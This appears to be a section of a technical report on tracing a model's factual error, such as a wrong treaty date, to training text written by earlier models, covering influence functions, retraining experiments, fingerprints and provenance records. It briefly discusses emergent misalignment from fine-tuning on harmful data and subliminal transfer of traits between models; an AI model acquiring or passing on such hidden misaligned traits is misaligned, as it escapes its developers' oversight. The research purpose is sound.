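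Most of the traits in these studies are general preferences or habits. A single wrong date for the Treaty of Halvern may be much harder to pass on through number lists. If Blank and colleagues are right, it would transfer only if a steering vector could make the model give that date. A tendency to guess dates instead of admitting ignorance seems more likely to transfer. A student that acquired this tendency could misdate the treaty without training on any text about treaties from its teacher.

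## What evidence can tie a failure to contamination

Suppose researchers have established that a model dates the Treaty of Halvern to 1724 because one of its MLPs retrieves that year. Before they can blame recursive contamination, they need support for three claims:

1. The network contains a computation that produces 1724.
2. The network would not contain that computation if its developers had left certain text out of the training data.
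3. An earlier model wrote that text.

The circuit supports only the first claim. The MLP may have learned the date from hundreds of pages, none of them decisive, or from one decisive page that a person wrote. Even if each claim has a 90% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is only 0.9³, or about 73%. Finding where the error began takes a further step, because the earlier model may have copied 1724 from a human author.

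### Different data, same weights

The finished weights can't establish the second claim by themselves, because different training data can lead to the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain why. At each training step, a network processes a small batch of examples, and its weights change by

change in weights = −(learning rate) × (average gradient of the batch)

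where an example's gradient describes how its loss would rise if the weights changed. Only the average matters. For a network with one weight, a batch with gradients 1 and 3 has the same effect as a batch with gradients 2 and 2. Thudi and colleagues searched for substitute batches that leave out a given example but produce nearly the same step.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls two datasets forgeable if training on either can feasibly produce the same weights, up to a small error at each step. Thudi and colleagues were concerned with companies that have to remove a person's data from a model. Such a company could keep the model unchanged and present a false training record that omits that person. They conclude that auditors have to examine the training procedure, because the weights can't prove that the company left the data out.

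In practice, data forging casts less doubt than it seems to on whether anyone can determine what a model was trained on, a concern that *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that suitable substitute batches are vanishingly rare among natural data. A forger would therefore need highly atypical examples, which statistical tests could detect, and two unrelated collections of web pages are very unlikely to produce the same network by accident.

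The treaty error doesn't need such an accident, since a human typo and an earlier model's mistake can be identical text.

Studying more examples of the same kind won't remove this ambiguity. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, gives the example of nineteenth-century doctors who blamed epidemics on bad air. Foul smells did predict disease, and further outbreaks in foul-smelling districts fitted both that theory and the germ theory. Evidence that separated the smell from the microbes helped decide between them. Tracing the MLP on a hundred more prompts would likewise produce results that fit both explanations. Researchers need an observation that would come out differently if a person had written the page.

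### Marks that training leaves in a network

A network's internals sometimes reveal part of its history. Emergent misalignment is a useful test case because researchers have produced it with several different datasets. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets developed nearly the same misalignment direction in their activations. If that were always true, the direction couldn't be used to identify which dataset caused the misalignment. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that all of those models started from one released checkpoint, so the result shows only that different datasets can produce similar directions in models that start from the same checkpoint.

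Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the direction depends on the format of the data. They compared directions by cosine similarity, averaged over layers. The direction from bad medical advice was similar to those from risky financial advice (0.77) and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos (0.80), but unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as computer code with the same content, the new direction's similarity to the original was only 0.46.

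A researcher who found one of these directions in a misaligned model could therefore infer something about the training data, for example that it probably looked more like advice than code. The researcher couldn't tell from the direction whether the data contained harmful medical advice or harmless bad taste. The inference would also require reference models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint on known data.

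Other marks identify a network's initial weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that these random weights leave a fingerprint that survives training, including later training on different data. Networks with different initial weights keep different fingerprints even when they are trained on the same data in the same order. The fingerprint can show that one model descends from another, but not what data either was trained on. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a classifier could tell apart the outputs of models that differed only in their initial weights or the order of their training data. A difference between two models is therefore weak evidence that they were trained on different text.

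Hadley and Gultepe recovered a steering vector from students of steered teachers, which is the closest thing to a mark left by a particular earlier model. They didn't find one in students of prompted teachers, and there is little reason to expect one after a model has copied one date from a web page.

### Estimating the effect of removing data

The most direct test of the second claim is to retrain the network without the suspect text. Let D be the training data, z one example, and m a measurement of the finished model, such as the gap between its scores for 1724 and 1742. Then

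effect of removing z = m(model trained on D without z) − m(model trained on D)

Influence functions estimate this without a separate training run for every page. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derive them as follows. Let L be the average loss over all N examples and ℓ the loss on z. Reducing the weight of z by a small amount ε changes the quantity that training minimises to

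L − εℓ

At the minimum, the gradient of this quantity is zero. As ε grows the minimum moves, and the gradient has to be zero at the new position too. This requires a shift in the weights of about ε × H⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of ℓ and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how L curves. Removing z completely corresponds to ε = 1/N, so

effect of removing z ≈ (1/N) × ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

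Here ∇ℓ describes how the example pulls on the weights, H⁻¹ converts the removal of that pull into a shift in the weights, and ∇m gives the effect of that shift on the measurement.

A very small model shows how accurate the formula can be. Suppose the model's only weight is its estimate of the treaty's year, and training minimises the average of ½(estimate − year)² over ten pages. Nine pages say 1742 and one wrongly says 1724, so the estimate is 1740.2. H is 1, and ∇ℓ for the wrong page is 1740.2 − 1724 = 16.2. The formula predicts that removing that page will raise the estimate by 16.2/10 = 1.62 years, and the true increase is 1.8 years.

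The approximation is good here because the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Their loss often has directions in which it is flat or curves downwards, and developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling. The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, it would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. Practical methods simplify the Hessian or, in the crudest cases, leave it out and compare the gradients of the training example and the answer.

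Starting with a text search takes much less computation. Barez and colleagues distinguish verbatim attribution, which looks for exact or near-exact matches between an output and the training data, from gradient-based attribution. A search for "Halvern" and "1724" could find every page with the error in that form, but it wouldn't measure the effect of any of them. Gradient-based attribution can also identify influential pages that share no wording with the output.

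### How well the estimates match retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers usually retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and check whether the method predicts how the outputs change. They report a rank correlation, where 1 means that the predicted and actual outputs are in the same order. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.464 for one of the better influence-function approximations on GPT-2, averaged over ten models.

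Random variation in the retrained models explains little of the shortfall. Vary and colleagues estimate that, in this experiment, the variance between runs on the same subset was 0.39 times the variance due to the choice of subset. They averaged over five runs per subset, so by their formula a perfect method would still have scored about

1/√(1 + 0.39/5) ≈ 0.96

Most of the gap must therefore come from the attribution method.

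A more exact calculation can better predict the effect of removing training data. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, work backwards through every step of a training run to compute how the result depends on the weight given to each example. When they removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while two established methods did no better than guessing. Their predictions were less accurate for larger removals because the method extrapolates in a straight line from the full dataset.

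This method needs the complete record of the training run, and some training procedures have to be modified before it works. Explaining one output takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, so retraining without the page would take less compute if only one page is suspect. The method is more useful when no particular page is suspected, because it scores every training example at once. Nobody has yet shown that it works for the full pretraining of a large language model.

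Factual errors seem particularly difficult to tie to contamination. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for example, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was not too common. On facts with at least ten supporting sentences, removing them lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 15.1% with one collection of texts and from 20.5% to 17.3% with Wikipedia.

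These small falls are the net result of larger losses and gains. In the first collection, the original model had learned roughly 113 of the 601 supported facts. The filtered model lost 52 of them but must have gained about 30 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one fact can help the model get another right. For example, if the data mentions Warsaw less often, the model may stop choosing it as the capital of the Czech Republic and choose Prague instead. They trained each version only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

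They then took the facts that did depend on the removed sentences and checked whether influence functions identified those sentences. In the first collection, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences for a fact mentioned both names. In Wikipedia, at most 26% did. With one method, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one name. A list of influential pages for the treaty error might therefore consist mostly of pages that mention Halvern but give no date. Results for larger models are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters in which a supporting document was among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

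*DATE-LM* (2025) reports more encouraging evidence from an experiment that closely resembles the treaty error. Researchers planted false facts in training data, for example by changing "Italy" to "Canada", then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name and retrained the model. Removing the examples ranked highest by attribution methods reduced the rate of false answers more than using simpler ways of ranking did. But planted errors are probably easier to trace than an error that has spread across the web in many versions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant and distracting documents make attribution less accurate.

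Redundancy also limits what removing a single page can show. If ten pages contain 1724 and any three would be enough for the model to learn it, removing one has no effect. Researchers have to remove the pages as a group, as they do with overdetermined pathways inside a network.

A researcher can calculate influence exactly and still measure the wrong thing. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that influence depends on the behaviour measured, the change made to the data and how the model is assumed to retrain. They used a classifier simple enough for exact calculation, and the rankings of training examples still differed between combinations of these choices. In the treaty example, a researcher who measures only the probability of "1724" may find pages that make every eighteenth-century year more likely. The gap between the scores for "1724" and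 "1742" is closer to what the researcher wants to explain.

### Random variation between training runs

Initial weights and data order vary between training runs, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each trained model as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. They define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed from the training data. The distribution can change even if its average doesn't. In one small experiment, removing a single example moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

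Researchers therefore have to say whether they are asking about newly trained models or about the particular model that failed. Ilyas and Engstrom study a particular model by fixing the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that only the data can change the outcome. If the records of those choices are lost, researchers can usually answer only the question about newly trained models.

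In an image-classification task, Vary and colleagues estimated that the variance between training runs on the same data was 3.43 times the variance from changing which half of the data they used. In two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Leaving out one web page would normally have a much smaller effect than leaving out half of the data, so variation between runs could easily hide it. Influence estimates are also unstable. *f-INE* (2025) found that three common methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changed.

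An invented example shows how many runs a comparison might need. Developers suspect a set of model-written articles about treaties. They train some models with the articles and some without, and ask each one for Halvern's date in thousands of different wordings. Models trained with the articles answer 1724 in 12% of cases on average, and models trained without them in 4%. In both groups, the rates of individual runs have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With n runs in each group, the standard error of the difference is

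3 × √(1/n + 1/n)

With five runs in each group, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the 8-point difference is about 4.2 standard errors. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large, and a 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 4 to 12 points. With one run in each group, the standard error is 4.2 points, and the same difference is only 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. The developers also couldn't estimate the standard deviation from one run per group, so they would have to know it from earlier experiments.

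Asking a single model more questions makes the estimate of its failure rate more precise, but the next training run may produce a model with a different rate.

If the articles never prevent the error, then about two thirds of the wrong answers from models trained on them, (12 − 4)/12, would not have occurred without them, and the remaining third would have occurred anyway. These rates don't show which kind of wrong answer a particular user received.

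### Separating the error from the rest of the text

Removing the suspect articles changes more than the number of times the model reads "1724". The training data is now smaller and contains less about treaties. The model might do better for that reason, as when removing Warsaw helped with Prague, or it might do worse because it has lost useful facts about the region. Developers can separate these effects by training further groups of models:

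| Change to the training data | What a comparison with the original models measures |
|---|---|
| Remove the suspect articles | The combined effect of losing the wrong date, the other content and the quantity of text |
| Remove equally many accurate human-written articles about similar treaties | The effect of having less text on the subject |
| Change 1724 to 1742 in the suspect articles and leave the rest alone | The effect of the wrong date |
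| Replace the suspect articles with human-written ones that contain the same wrong date | The effect of model-written text apart from the date |

The last row matters most for contamination. If the failure rate stays at 12% after the replacement, the model learned the date as readily from people as from another model. The articles may still have caused the failure, but the retraining results don't depend on who wrote them, so only evidence about their authorship could support the third claim. If the replacement lowers the failure rate, something in the model-written text made the error easier to learn, and developers could look for it.

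When a model acquires a trait through subliminal learning, its training data may contain no visible error to correct, so researchers instead compare training on that data with training on data from a neutral copy of the teacher model.

Contamination is harder to trace when it passes through several generations of models. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that when a learner's behaviour affects the data it trains on later, removing one example also changes that later data. Suppose a human typo led a first model to write 50 articles with the date 1724, and a second model trained on both the typo and the articles. Retraining the second model without the typo would probably change little, because the 50 articles would still be in its training data. To measure the typo's full effect, developers would have to retrain the first model without it, have that model write new articles,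 and train the second model on those. An investigator could reasonably name either the typo or the articles as a cause, as long as they state which comparison supports the claim.

### Weighing evidence about the origin

Most investigators won't be able to run all of these experiments, and will have to combine weaker evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much each piece should change their estimate:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence under contamination) / (probability of the evidence under the other origins)

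Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% chance that contamination caused the treaty error, which is odds of 3 to 7. The model then answers 1724 again. The investigator would expect this equally under every origin, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 30%. A detector then flags the page with the wrong date as model-written, which the investigator judges twice as likely under contamination. The odds rise to 6 to 7, a chance of about 46%. Finally, the investigator finds a log showing that an earlier model generated the same article a week before it appeared online. If this evidence is independent and 20 times as likely under contamination, the odds become 120 to 7, a chance of about 94%.

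"Independent" here means that, once the origin is known, one piece of evidence doesn't make the other more likely. Two detectors that look for the same features of a text aren't independent. If the investigator ran a second one and doubled the odds again, the chance would rise from 46% to 63%, although the second detector had added little new information.

Evidence about the internal cause can help to a limited extent. Suppose the other 70% consists of a 30% chance of a human typo and a 40% chance that the model generalised wrongly from correct pages. If researchers prove that the network stored the date 1724 rather than inferring it from a regional pattern, they rule out wrong generalisation, and the chance of contamination rises from 30% to 50%. Further study of the circuit can't raise it any more, because both remaining origins would produce the same stored date.

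These figures are only as reliable as the ratios used to calculate them. A log is much weaker evidence if the earlier model was quoting a human-written page at the time, and the investigator has to account for that before choosing a factor of 20.

### Records, ancestors, retraining and internals

The main sources of evidence support different claims, so a large amount of one can't make up for the absence of another:

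| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | An earlier model wrote the text, and the text was in the training data | Whether the text had any effect |
| Tests on an ancestor model | The earlier model makes the same error | Whether both models learned it from a common source |
| Filtered retraining | The text makes the failure more frequent | Who wrote the text |
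| Internal comparison across generations | The internal cause appeared at a certain stage or in a certain generation | Which text in that stage was responsible |

Provenance records are the only direct evidence of authorship, and their dates are often the most useful part. If an archived copy of a page predates the suspected ancestor, that ancestor can't have written it. Developers also need to record which documents each training batch contained, since a page that was online at the right time may never have been used in training.

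If an ancestor model is still available, researchers can easily ask it for the date. If it reliably answers 1742, it is a less likely source of the error, although it may have made the mistake only in certain contexts. If it answers 1724, it still may not be the source, because both models may have learned the date from the same human author. Unusual errors that both models share are more informative. Scholars use shared copying mistakes to work out which manuscript was copied from which, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently. Similarly, if both models name the same invented diplomat as a signatory of the treaty, and no human-written page mentions the diplomat, a common human source becomes much less likely.

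Comparing internals works best with copies of the model saved during training. If the MLP begins to retrieve 1724 just after training on the batch with the suspect articles, the timing supports a connection, and researchers can test it by rerunning that part of the training without those articles. Comparisons between generations need more care because developers sometimes build a new model by further training an old one. The new model then starts with the old model's weights, so a faulty circuit found in both may have come from those weights rather than from model-written text.

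A strong case would therefore combine an intervention that identifies the internal cause, repeated retraining that links that cause to the suspect articles, and records showing that an earlier model wrote them. The main obstacles are cost and missing records. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that every weight, activation and gradient in a training run can be measured, and every training sample inspected. But developers would have to decide to keep the records before knowing which failure they would need to explain.

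### What outsiders can conclude

An outsider who can't see the training data can still learn something about which other models a model is related to. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models using a fingerprint based on their tokens. The average similarity was 0.48 for models trained independently on identical data, 0.39 for models fine-tuned from a shared base, and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. For each of five models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model R1, the method ranked the correct base model first or second among the candidates.

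That result identifies the network each model started from but not the teacher whose text it learned from, and the teacher matters more for contamination. High similarity between two models might also reflect shared human-written data, and it is not evidence about any particular failure.

Outsiders can search web archives for the first appearance of the wrong date, query public models that existed at the time, and look for shared invented details. They can also train copies of an open model with and without the suspect articles, which would show whether such text can cause the error in a model of that kind. But the deployed model may not have been trained on those articles, and even if it was, it may have learned the date from something else.

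Suppose an outsider finds that the date 1724 first appeared online in an article known to be by an older model. The newer model repeats both the date and the article's invented diplomat. The outsider could reasonably conclude that the error probably came from the older model's text, directly or through pages that copied it. But the outsider would need the developer's data and a retraining experiment to claim that the newer model would have answered 1742 without that text.
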